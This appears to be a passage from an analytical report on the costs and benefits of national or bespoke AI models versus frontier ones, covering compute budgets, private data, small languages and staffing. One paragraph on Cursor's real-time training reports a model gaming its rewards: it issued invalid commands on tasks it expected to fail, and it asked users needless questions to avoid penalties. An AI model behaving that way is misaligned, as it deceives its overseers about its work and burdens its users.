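The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations taken alone give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues distrust but could not explain. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Their central estimate was ninefold when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date rather than the most capable models.

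Scores on Epoch AI's capability index show that a given level of ability is getting cheaper while the best models keep improving. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters, scored 130.8. The margins of error overlap, so the two were about level. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 that same month.

By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a follower on a flat budget also falls behind quickly. Frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods contributed about 0.30. A developer that adopted every improvement but never increased its computing would therefore fall behind by 0.25 units a year, or five to six months of frontier progress. To keep its lag constant, it would have to multiply its training computing by about 4.5 every year. According to Epoch AI, training computing has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly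 because developers spent more. A national programme that began with a $10 million run would need $45 million the next year and about $200 million the year after, minus any savings from cheaper chips.

Not every improvement works as well at a small scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A follower with small runs would get less from the same published method than a frontier laboratory. Ho and colleagues assume progress is equal at all scales, but they had too little data to test this.

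Figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that the size of the final training run matters less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including models that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that some models used far less than 10^26 operations.

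*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes, citing McCandlish's posts, that the count includes reinforcement learning on graded tasks as well as pretraining. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same forum thread, thought that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the count for a student model's own training run omits the computing that went into its teacher.

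If $140 million of chip time is enough for most Claude models, many governments and large companies could afford the final training run. They would still lack Anthropic's unpublished methods, which Anthropic found with a research budget many times larger than the cost of any single run. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of this research and to speed it up even if training runs stop growing. That would widen the gap between developers who have such systems and developers who wait for publications.

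Some of the improvement comes after pretraining, which helps owners who start from someone else's model. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. A developer with a good downloaded base model might make similar gains without repeating the pretraining, but would still have to pay for graded tasks and for experiments to find out which of them work.

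### National budgets compared with these sums

Governments announced the sums below between 2023 and 2025. The last two columns assume that each programme spends everything on H100-class chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. Real programmes also pay for staff, data and testing, so the dollar figures are upper limits.

| Programme | Announced resources | Million chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
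| Netherlands, GPT-NL | €13.5 million (about $15 million) | 7.5 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| India, allocation to the company Sarvam AI | 4,096 H100 chips for six months | 18 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Singapore, programme behind the SEA-LION models | S$70 million (about $52 million) | 26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| South Korea, national model contest | 530 billion won (about $370 million) | 185 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

Several countries can afford to train a large model once. On paper, the Korean funding would cover a training run larger than those behind most of the 2026 Claude models, and Sarvam's chips could do about a quarter of a 10^26-operation run. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL used much less computation for Apertus, an open model released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^24 operations, or $9 million of chip time at these prices.

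They cannot afford to do it as often as a frontier laboratory, or to run as many experiments first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. A fleet of that size could do the work of Sarvam's six-month allocation in under eleven hours, and could finish the 10^26 run in 41 hours. South Korea's whole budget, meant to last until 2027 and shared among several teams, equals less than four days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

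The Chinese companies are a more encouraging comparison. MiniMax, which built Humain's Arabic model, and Z.ai each spent a little over $300 million in the periods Voronoi covers, less than the South Korean contest's total. A country that gave one capable developer a few hundred million dollars a year could plausibly fund similar work. If it splits the same money among several teams, each has to pay for its own experiments, and the teams end up making the same discoveries separately.

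How far such programmes' models trail on tests depends on more than money, but their budgets are better suited to an occasional large training run, or to steadily adapting other developers' models, than to trying to keep pace with frontier developers.

### When replacing a commercial model saves money

An owner who only wants to spend less can work out how much use a bespoke model needs. The yearly volume at which the two options cost the same is

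break-even tokens = yearly fixed cost ÷ (commercial price per token − own running cost per token)

Suppose an agency pays $5 per million tokens and could instead run its own model for $1 per million in extra electricity and machine time, saving $4. If its own model also costs $2 million a year regardless of use, the agency would need to process 500 billion tokens a year, or about 1.4 billion a day, to break even.

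Few offices use that much. The tax office with a million long requests a year would use only 102 billion tokens and pay Anthropic $880,000 for Mythos 5.2. A bespoke model with fixed costs of $2 million would cost the office more than that even if running it were free.

The yearly fixed cost includes the cost of training divided by the number of years the model stays useful. Suppose the agency pays $1.2 million to adapt and test a model and $800,000 a year for staff and reserved machines. If the model lasts three years, the yearly fixed cost is $1.2 million and the break-even volume is 300 billion tokens. If it lasts one year, the figures rise to $2 million and 500 billion.

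Where users can choose between models, one year may be a more realistic assumption for a model's useful life. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a "Red Queen rate", which multiplies the response of demand to a model's ability by the speed at which the frontier improves. The rate was about 2.3 log points a year in a sample of 93 model versions. At that rate, an unchanged model would keep around a tenth of its share of use after a year, if nothing else changed. Civil servants whose employer provides only one model cannot switch, so an in-house model can last longer, but the agency still loses whatever a better model would have done for it.

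Commercial prices also change, and the break-even volume is very sensitive to them. In the table, the fixed cost stays at $2 million and the running cost at $1 per million tokens.

| Commercial price per million tokens | Saving | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | $6.50 | about 310 billion |
| $5.00 | $4.00 | 500 billion |
| $2.50 | $1.50 | about 1,330 billion |
| $0.70 | none | never |

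The last row shows the price of a hosted model that costs about a seventh as much as the $5 one, as DeepSeek V4 did relative to Claude Opus 4.7. An agency that can accept an open-weight model on somebody else's servers should compare its own model with that price, and the comparison shows that the bespoke model would save no money.

Buyers who expect commercial prices to rise, as the French AI and Digital Council did in June, have a better case for building their own models. Anthropic's accounts give that expectation only modest support. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for convertible notes that had gained value. The operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and without share-based pay and charitable gifts the company made $1.6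 billion. Rubio-Licht blames computing costs for most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating profit of 11% of revenue for the same quarter, so items excluded from the adjusted figure must account for most of that loss. Anthropic does not seem to need a large price rise to cover its current costs, though its spending commitments could change that.

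Small owners also tend to underestimate the cost of idle machines. A server with eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $140,000 a year whether anyone uses it or not. Running constantly at 5,000 tokens a second, it would process 158 billion tokens a year at 89 cents per million. If it is busy only a tenth of the time, each million tokens costs $8.90, more than any commercial price in the table. An office that works eight hours a day on weekdays leaves its machines idle for three quarters of the week.

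The developer of a general model serves customers in many time zones and industries, which partly evens out demand. It can also use quiet hours for research. Anthropic schedules training around peak demand to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The owner of a bespoke model can do the same only if it has enough training work to fill its quiet hours.

A general developer's larger advantage is that it can spread its fixed costs over more users. Anthropic's sales were reportedly running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If customers pay an average of $5 per million tokens, Anthropic sells 13,000 trillion tokens a year at that rate. A $140 million training run then adds about one cent to the cost of a million tokens. An owner that spread the cost of the same run over 500 billion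 tokens would have to add $280 per million.

Research costs spread in the same way. If 60% of Anthropic's computing bill still goes to research, as the 2025 figures suggest, that is about $24 billion a year, or less than $2 per million tokens at the assumed volume. Customers share the cost of a research programme that none of them could pay for alone. A small model adapted to one job can offset this advantage if it costs a fraction as much to run and the volume is high. Sorting millions of invoices or customs forms fits that description better than answering varied questions from a ministry's staff.

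Below the break-even volume, the formula gives the extra cost of being independent of a supplier. At the original costs, an agency that uses 100 billion tokens a year saves $400,000 on them but pays $2 million, so it spends an extra $1.6 million a year to keep its data in-house and its model out of a supplier's control.

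## What private and local data add

An organization that cannot match a frontier developer's spending may still hold data the developer has never seen. A hospital has patient notes, a bank has decades of credit decisions, and a regional broadcaster may own most of the recorded speech in its language. This data improves a model only if it contains information the base model lacks, there is enough of it, and it resembles the work the model will do.

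### When more data helps

Training changes a model most where it predicts badly. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and training pushes up the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is almost twenty times as strong for a token given a probability of 2% (0.98) as for one given 95% (0.05). A base model therefore learns very little from text it already predicts well, however specialised the text looks.

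Before paying for any training, an owner can check how well a model already predicts the data by measuring its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, measured candidate base models' perplexity on its own unpublished code to help it choose one, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). High perplexity does not prove that a text is useful, because customer numbers and scanning errors are also hard to predict, and a model gains nothing from learning them.

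Quantity matters because a model usually needs to see a fact several times, in different wording, to retain it. The form of the data matters too, since a model trained on an archive of credit memos learns to write credit memos but can't learn from them which borrowers repaid unless the bank attaches the outcomes.

Owners' data vary in how easily a frontier developer could obtain the same material. Statutes, company filings and open-access journals are public, so the large laboratories can collect them and probably have. A licensed archive gives its buyer an advantage only while the contract is exclusive. The medical search company OpenEvidence licenses journal articles, for example, but publishers can license the same archive to more than one company, and OpenAI has bought access to the archives of the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the Financial Times. Private records such as case files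 and patient notes are harder for outsiders to obtain, but much of their content is routine or true of only one person. Private data can also be scarce. Armed forces, for example, have few recordings of actual combat.

Records of users' work come closest to the form that training needs, because they show what people did with a model's output, such as which suggestions they kept and which they corrected. Text in a small language is often public but scarce, and a frontier developer has little commercial reason to look for more.

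### BloombergGPT

The best-known attempt to turn a specialist archive into a specialist model is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg pretrained from scratch and described in March 2023 (Wu, İrsoy et al., 2023). Bloomberg gathered 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion of them. The model beat the open general models of the time on financial tasks and kept up with them on general ones.

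Bloomberg's own journalists and analysts wrote only 4.9 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the collection. About 82% of the financial half came from web pages that Bloomberg had selected for their financial content, and most of the company filings came from a public American database. Bloomberg had spent years choosing and cleaning this material, but a developer of a general model would have picked up much of it by crawling the web.

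OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran it on the public tests that Bloomberg had used and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores. The table also gives the score of the best small model that other researchers had trained specifically for each task. The first four rows are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The last row is accuracy.

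| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in loan and other agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step questions on company figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons without special financial training. It led by more than 30 points on both news sentiment and questions that required calculation, and Li and colleagues suggest that its larger size may explain the difference. BloombergGPT won only at finding names, on a test of 98 samples, and even there an older general model, GPT-NeoX, scored 61.0.

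The small models in the last column did much better than BloombergGPT, and two of them beat GPT-4 by wide margins. Researchers had trained each one on labelled examples of the task it would face. The best model for finding names used a simple statistical method, and its score depended largely on how well the training data matched the test data. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements and 17.2 after training on general news. On these tasks, a few thousand labels in the right form helped more than hundreds of billions of tokens about finance.

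### Tuning on one firm's judgement

A July 2026 Financial Times article presented a more hopeful version of the data argument. According to *Small but mighty* (2026), a summary of the article by the law firm CMS, larger general models often quickly overtake models tuned for a whole field such as law or medicine, but tuning on a single firm's data may give a lasting advantage. The article gave one example from a hedge fund and one from law.

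CMS does not name the hedge fund, but its figures match an experiment by Bridgewater Associates. In Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's researchers describe six tasks from an investor's day, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or finding where the boilerplate in a research report begins. Frontier models got about half of the answers right when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised accuracy to the mid-70s in percentage terms, and automatic prompt optimisation did not improve it further. The best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%.

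Bridgewater then tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, and reached 84.7% accuracy. On a thousand documents, the tuned model would make 153 mistakes against 218 for GPT 5.5, a reduction the press reported as "almost 30 per cent". It also cost 13.8 times less to run.

Bridgewater first bought its labels from vendors whose staff were not investors, and models trained on them performed poorly. The team then trained a model on the flawed labels and had it judge the same documents again. Where the model disagreed with a label, either the label was wrong or the case was difficult, so the team sent only those documents to Bridgewater's own investors for correction.

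Good labels were still not enough, because standard reinforcement fine-tuning took Qwen from 44.8% to only 73.5%, which is worse than GPT 5.5 with a good prompt. The team changed the method to train on one task at a time in rotation, limit how far any single answer could move the parameters, and penalise the model for drifting from the best earlier version of itself. Removing any one of these changes reduced accuracy to between 72% and 75%. Another firm with equally good private labels but less skilled engineers could have ended up with a model worse than the one it could rent.

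As The Decoder pointed out, the comparison is not independent, because Thinking Machines sells the tuning service that Bridgewater used. The evidence that the advantage will last is also thin. Bridgewater found GPT 5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT 5.2 although it cost 43% more, which suggests that general progress helps slowly on these tasks. But this compares only two versions of one model family, and stronger models have come out since the experiment.

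The legal example matches a test by Fireworks, a company that trains and hosts open-weight models. The test used 100 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, published by Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Each task requires a finished piece of legal work, and a model passes only if its work meets every criterion on an expert's list.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 100 | Average share of criteria met | Cost of running all 100 |
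|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, tuned on examples | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 |
| GLM 5.1, able to consult Opus 4.7 | 18 | not given | $368 |

The press reports that the tuned Kimi cost an eleventh as much as Opus refer to the cost of running the models, $84 against $954. CMS mistook this for the cost of training them. The untuned Kimi was already cheaper than Opus, so tuning did not produce the saving. Tuning added four passes in a hundred tasks, which put Kimi one pass ahead of Opus. With so few tasks, chance alone could move either model's score by three or four passes, so that lead means very little, and Opus still met more of the criteria. An open-weight model that could ask Opus for advice did better than both, though it asked less than once per task on average.

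Fireworks produced the training data in this example by running Kimi on the benchmark's tasks and keeping the attempts that met the criteria, so none of it came from a firm. This is tuning for a whole field, the kind that the Financial Times expected general models to overtake, so it cannot support the claim about firm-level data. Harvey's own legal model, Tenet, is also tuned for the whole field and used no customer data. Harvey built it from Kimi K3 over two months with about 1,750 practice tasks and 150 chips, and nearly doubled the number of unseen tasks that the model passed. At $4 per chip-hour, the chips would have cost about $860,000.

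Tests on real firms' records are only beginning. Practice Source's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* reports that Harvey is running pilots that train open models on how particular law firms handle complex work. Until those pilots produce results, Bridgewater's experiment is the main evidence for the Financial Times' claim.

### Learning from users at work

Cursor constantly receives evidence about whether its model's work was any good, which most model owners lack. It built Composer 2 by continuing Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large body of code, then using reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions. To test whether the extra pretraining helped, the company gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, then the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had learned to predict Cursor's code better also earned higher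 rewards afterwards.

Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, which Cursor considered comparable to the best systems of early 2026. Cursor trusts its private test more. That test uses tasks from its engineers' sessions, where the typical request is 390 characters long and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code. In two widely used public tests, the requests are three to eight times as long and the solutions change seven to ten lines. A model tuned for vaguer requests and larger changes may be more useful to Cursor's customers than public scores suggest, but outsiders cannot check this because the test is private.

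Real users also supply training signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again in about five hours. In a trial on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but a company that repeats the cycle several times a day might accumulate many of them.

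Training on records of behaviour can also teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which its model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users needless questions before risky edits, because it earned no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems, but a smaller owner may not watch as closely.

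Cursor has some of the best usage data in its field, but it concluded that it also needed a frontier developer's computing power. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and was second cheapest per task. That model still used the Kimi K2.5 base, and Cursor was by then training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's chips as a main benefit. The two have since trained Grok 4.7 together. Frontier developers also sell coding tools, so they can collect similar usage data from users who allow it.

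### Small languages

Even widely spoken languages have a severe shortage of text. The German part of FineWeb2 contains about 350 billion tokens, assuming 1.5 tokens per word, while the Swiss model Apertus trained on over forty times as many. The shortage is worse for Cantonese because its speakers mostly write in standard Chinese and use written Cantonese for chats and forums.

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes work nearly as well as fresh text, and further passes soon add little. Four passes would stretch the German corpus to the equivalent of 1.4 trillion tokens. Models also carry knowledge from one language to another, so a base model that learned chemistry in English needs only enough Indonesian to talk about it. This is why adapting a multilingual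 base model suits a small language better than pretraining from scratch.

A developer can translate as much English text into the target language as it can pay for, but the result tends to read like a translation, and a translated American contract still describes American law. Training on synthetic text written by a stronger model is a form of distillation and has the same limits. If the stronger model already writes good Cantonese, the owner could use that model instead. Transcribing local radio or scanning local archives costs more but adds material that frontier models may lack.

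Tokenisation makes small languages more expensive to process. A developer builds a model's vocabulary by repeatedly joining the characters that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other scripts break into many pieces. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Users of languages that need more tokens pay more, wait longer and can fit less text into each request.

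General developers can remove much of this handicap if they choose to. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, its new vocabulary cut a sample Gujarati sentence from 145 tokens to 33 and its English version from 27 to 24. A job that costs 88 cents in English at Mythos 5.2's prices would cost $4.73 in Gujarati at the old ratio and $1.21 at the new one. An owner adapting another developer's base model can also add tokens for its language, but must then train the model to use them.

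Some European projects also restrict themselves to text that they believe they may lawfully use. The Apertus team left out websites whose owners tell AI crawlers to stay away, including pages that others had collected years earlier. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues, at the universities that built Apertus, measured the effect of such rules by training models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without the excluded sites. General knowledge scores did not fall, but leaving out the major publishers lowered scores in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

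A likely reason is that the open web repeats general knowledge many times, while a publisher may hold the only good account of a specialised subject. Small languages have the same problem, since a few newspapers may supply much of their edited prose. To address this, the Dutch GPT-NL project reached an agreement in 2025 with Dutch news publishers, who will contribute their archives in return for a share of the model's income. Such agreements take negotiation and money, and the project's total budget is only €13.5 million. But they let a ministry or court use the model with less fear of a copyright claim, which matters to such buyers even if it doesn't improve test scores.

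### Whether retrieval gives a general model the same data

Retrieval lets a firm supply its private facts to the best general model without any training. This usually works better than training a model on those facts, because prices, contract terms and patients' blood test results change too often for training to keep up.

Judgement is harder to look up. Bridgewater's researchers argue that a prompt conveys only what an expert can put into words, and they found that the firm's investors could not fully explain their choices. Their trained Qwen model led the frontier models by 6.5 points, but the experiment does not settle the matter, because Bridgewater trained Qwen on labelled documents and gave the frontier models only instructions. Bridgewater reports no test in which a frontier model was also shown the most similar past documents with the investors' verdicts. In Li and colleagues' tests,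 worked examples raised GPT-4's scores by one to three points on sentiment and headlines, and by 21 points on finding names.

Size also makes retrieval harder. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes an invented law firm with 266 client matters and 108 million tokens of files. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 searched these files to answer 250 questions about precedents, clients and outcomes. They took at least five minutes per question, and their answers met only about half of the criteria. The models mostly reasoned correctly about what they found but stopped searching too early, and neither gave a complete answer to questions that required a long list of matters.

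Harvey and its partner Engram then trained a small, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same files. The model explored the archive in advance, wrote a million tokens of structured notes and stored part of the content in its parameters. It performed about as well as leading frontier models at a tenth of the cost per question. Both companies sell alternatives to plain retrieval, and the firm's files were synthetic.

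Some of that gain may not require training, because a frontier model could read the same notes. Pereyra and Grupen also recommend building indexes and summaries once and reusing them. Harvey compared its trained model with frontier models at different levels of reasoning effort and with a Qwen model that had not studied the files, so it is unclear how much the notes and the training each contributed. The low cost per question is a more certain advantage, since it comes partly from using a much smaller model.

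If private data does protect its owner, it does so through the expert judgements attached to it, which the owner has to keep producing as markets, laws and clients change. CMS asks whether employees will willingly train a tool that could replace them. An investor who expects to be replaced has little reason to correct labels carefully, and a model learned poorly from the wrong labels in Bridgewater's first dataset.

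## The people needed to build and maintain a model

Bridgewater needed both investors to label its documents and engineers who could rewrite a training method that did not work. A model's owner can rent chips and license data, but such engineers are scarcer, and the frontier laboratories compete for them.

### The skills a project needs

Training a model from scratch takes specialist work on data, training systems, reinforcement learning, evaluation and serving. The South Korean start-up Motif Technologies released Motif 3, a model with 314 billion parameters, in August 2026. The paper *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes each kind of work in unusual detail.

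Data specialists choose and filter the text and decide how much of each kind the model trains on. The Motif 3 team trained its model on 12.5 trillion tokens. It started with 19 datasets and ended with 57, and raised the share of code, mathematics and reasoning as training went on. The team also built its own tokeniser, which needs 24% to 37% fewer tokens for Korean text than the tokenisers of Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

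Systems engineers make hundreds or thousands of chips work as one machine. The chips advance in step, so the slowest one delays the rest. In one of Motif's examples, an uneven mix of long and short documents gave one chip 3.54 times the average work. Motif's team divided the work differently for different layers of the model and wrote a scheduler that gives the most demanding text to the least busy machines. It also wrote its own kernels, the small programs that run on the chip.

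Somebody also has to notice when a training run is going wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sometimes starts sending most tokens to a few experts, and the others stop learning. This happened occasionally in Motif 3's earliest layers. The team copied the router settings from a healthy neighbouring layer into the failing one, and the problem did not return.

After pretraining, the team used reinforcement learning to train six specialist versions of the model on 13 kinds of automatically checked tasks, and trained a seventh on examples of software engineering. It then distilled all seven into one model. Earlier, the team had trained and evaluated a rough version to find its failures, written examples aimed at them, and restarted fine-tuning from the pretrained model. Serving, the job of making the finished model answer quickly and cheaply, again required custom kernels.

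Systems and serving skills are probably the scarcest, because engineers learn them on large clusters and few organisations have one. Motif had a head start because it split off from Moreh, an AI infrastructure company, in February 2025. The division of labour on its video model also suggests that these skills are scarce. *Motif-Video 2B* (Cheung, Ha and colleagues, 2026) lists nine core contributors. Six shared model design, evaluation, training and data, while two worked only on kernels and on splitting the work across chips.

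An owner who adapts a base model can leave much of the systems work to that model's developer and to free software. An owner who only uses retrieval needs search engineers instead. Both still need people who can evaluate the result, at the start and again whenever the base model changes.

### How many people build a model

Author lists are the best public evidence of team size.

| Model | Developer | People named |
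|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google, United States | about 3,300 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI, United States | about 280 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek, China | about 200 |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss universities and partners | about 100 |
| Motif 3 (2026) | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 27 |
| EuroLLM (2024) | European universities and companies | 15 |

Developers compile these lists differently. Google's includes people from across a company that also designs its own chips. About 150 of the 200 people DeepSeek listed worked in research and engineering, and the others labelled data or handled business and legal matters. Motif has given different figures for its own staff. In July 2026 it described itself as a start-up with about 30 developers (서 (2026), *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*). In November its chief executive, Junghwan Lim, told the news site iNews24 that it had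 31 employees, 14 of whom worked directly on models (서 (2026), *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프*).

A small team usually builds a small model. The fifteen people behind EuroLLM's first paper released one with 1.7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Motif 3's size. A national project that wants a larger model can hire a foreign team, as Humain did with MiniMax for its Arabic model of 428 billion parameters, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN unveils humain-m3 Arabic frontier model built with MiniMax* (2026). But MiniMax's engineers keep the experience, so Humain will need them again for the next version unless they also train Saudi staff.

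### Pay, migration and retention

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few people get far more. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people received offers that large.

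Public bodies pay much less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tries harder than most public bodies to attract researchers, advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. The standard US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 that year, about an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award alone.

Yet the total cost of a small team at frontier pay is modest. Fourteen people at $1.5 million each would cost $21 million a year. That is more than the Netherlands' whole budget for GPT-NL, but under 6% of what South Korea set aside for its national contest. For a wealthy government, civil-service pay rules are often the bigger obstacle. South Korea avoided them by giving chips to private companies, which can set their own salaries.

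The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry calculated in 2025 that South Korea had lost a net 0.36 AI specialists per 10,000 inhabitants through migration in 2024, which placed it 35th of 38 rich countries. Germany had gained 2.13 and the United States 1.07. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas, and Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen 80% in a single year.

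Researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. A smaller country therefore has a better chance of keeping researchers who have not yet left. China has shown that relying on such researchers can work. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

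*The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton et al., 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, credits the American lead in AI largely to talent and capital. Its talent score counts leading published researchers, the institutions that employ them and AI job titles on LinkedIn. An engineer who writes excellent kernels but never publishes barely affects the score, so it is a poor guide to whether a country could run a large training effort.

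Keeping people is as hard as finding them. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, which British universities helped to produce. After Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million, many British researchers moved to the United States or left academia. Frontier companies lose staff too. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired at least two years earlier, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

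A company the size of OpenAI can replace a third of its recruits, but a small project may lose its only expert on some part of the system. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (Lee, Lim et al., 2025) lists 25 contributors to an earlier Motif model, and 17 of them appear in the Motif 3 list a year later. The missing eight include two of the four core contributors. Some of the eight may have changed projects, since one was a core contributor to the video model in April 2026.

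Defence ministries have even fewer people to choose from, because secret work usually requires citizenship and a security clearance. In a 2022 count by the think tank MacroPolo, only 37% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, and 38% had earned it in China. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, from companies including Meta and OpenAI, part-time lieutenant colonels. Part-time advisers can help a ministry choose suppliers, but they can't run a training cluster. A ministry that can't pay for a full training team or get one cleared could still employ a few people to test and adapt models that others have built.

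### How close a small team can come

Motif is the best current evidence that a small team can build a strong general model. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of three rivals in South Korea's national contest, but was still eliminated. The company told 서 that it needed about 700 government-supplied chips and five months.

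Published work saved the team much of the labour. About 70% of the pretraining text came from collections that Nvidia had already cleaned and released. The design builds on DeepSeek's methods for compressing the information a model stores about a text and for balancing the load across experts. The final distillation followed recipes from Xiaomi and Nvidia. Motif's own variation on DeepSeek's compression method gave a useful but comparatively small saving, reaching the same loss with 9.2% fewer training tokens in a test on smaller models.

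The design also kept the training run small. Each token passes through only 13.2 billion of the model's parameters, so pretraining took about 10^24 operations by the usual formula, a hundredth of the total for a 10^26-operation run. A smaller run needs fewer chips and fewer engineers to keep them working.

Other developers also publish the materials and methods behind their results. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. In October 2025 the company Hugging Face published *The Smol Training Playbook*, more than 200 pages on how its team chose a design and what went wrong during training. Newcomers can use these materials to avoid many expensive mistakes, but the materials don't include the frontier laboratories' unpublished methods.

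Lim credits his company's success to the energy of a small, select team. He told 서 that a former employee who moved to another AI developer found its chips idle compared with Motif's. Lim is promoting a company that is raising money, but the author lists support his account of how hard the team works. Seven of the thirteen core contributors to Motif 3 were also core contributors to the video model four months earlier. The same people are due to finish Motif 4 in the first quarter of 2027, when the company also plans to start selling access to its models. Nvidia, which plans to invest in Motif, has published instructions for running Motif 3 faster, so some of the scarce expertise in serving models came from outside the company. Motif has yet to show whether fourteen people can support paying customers and still build new models.

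### AI agents as research staff

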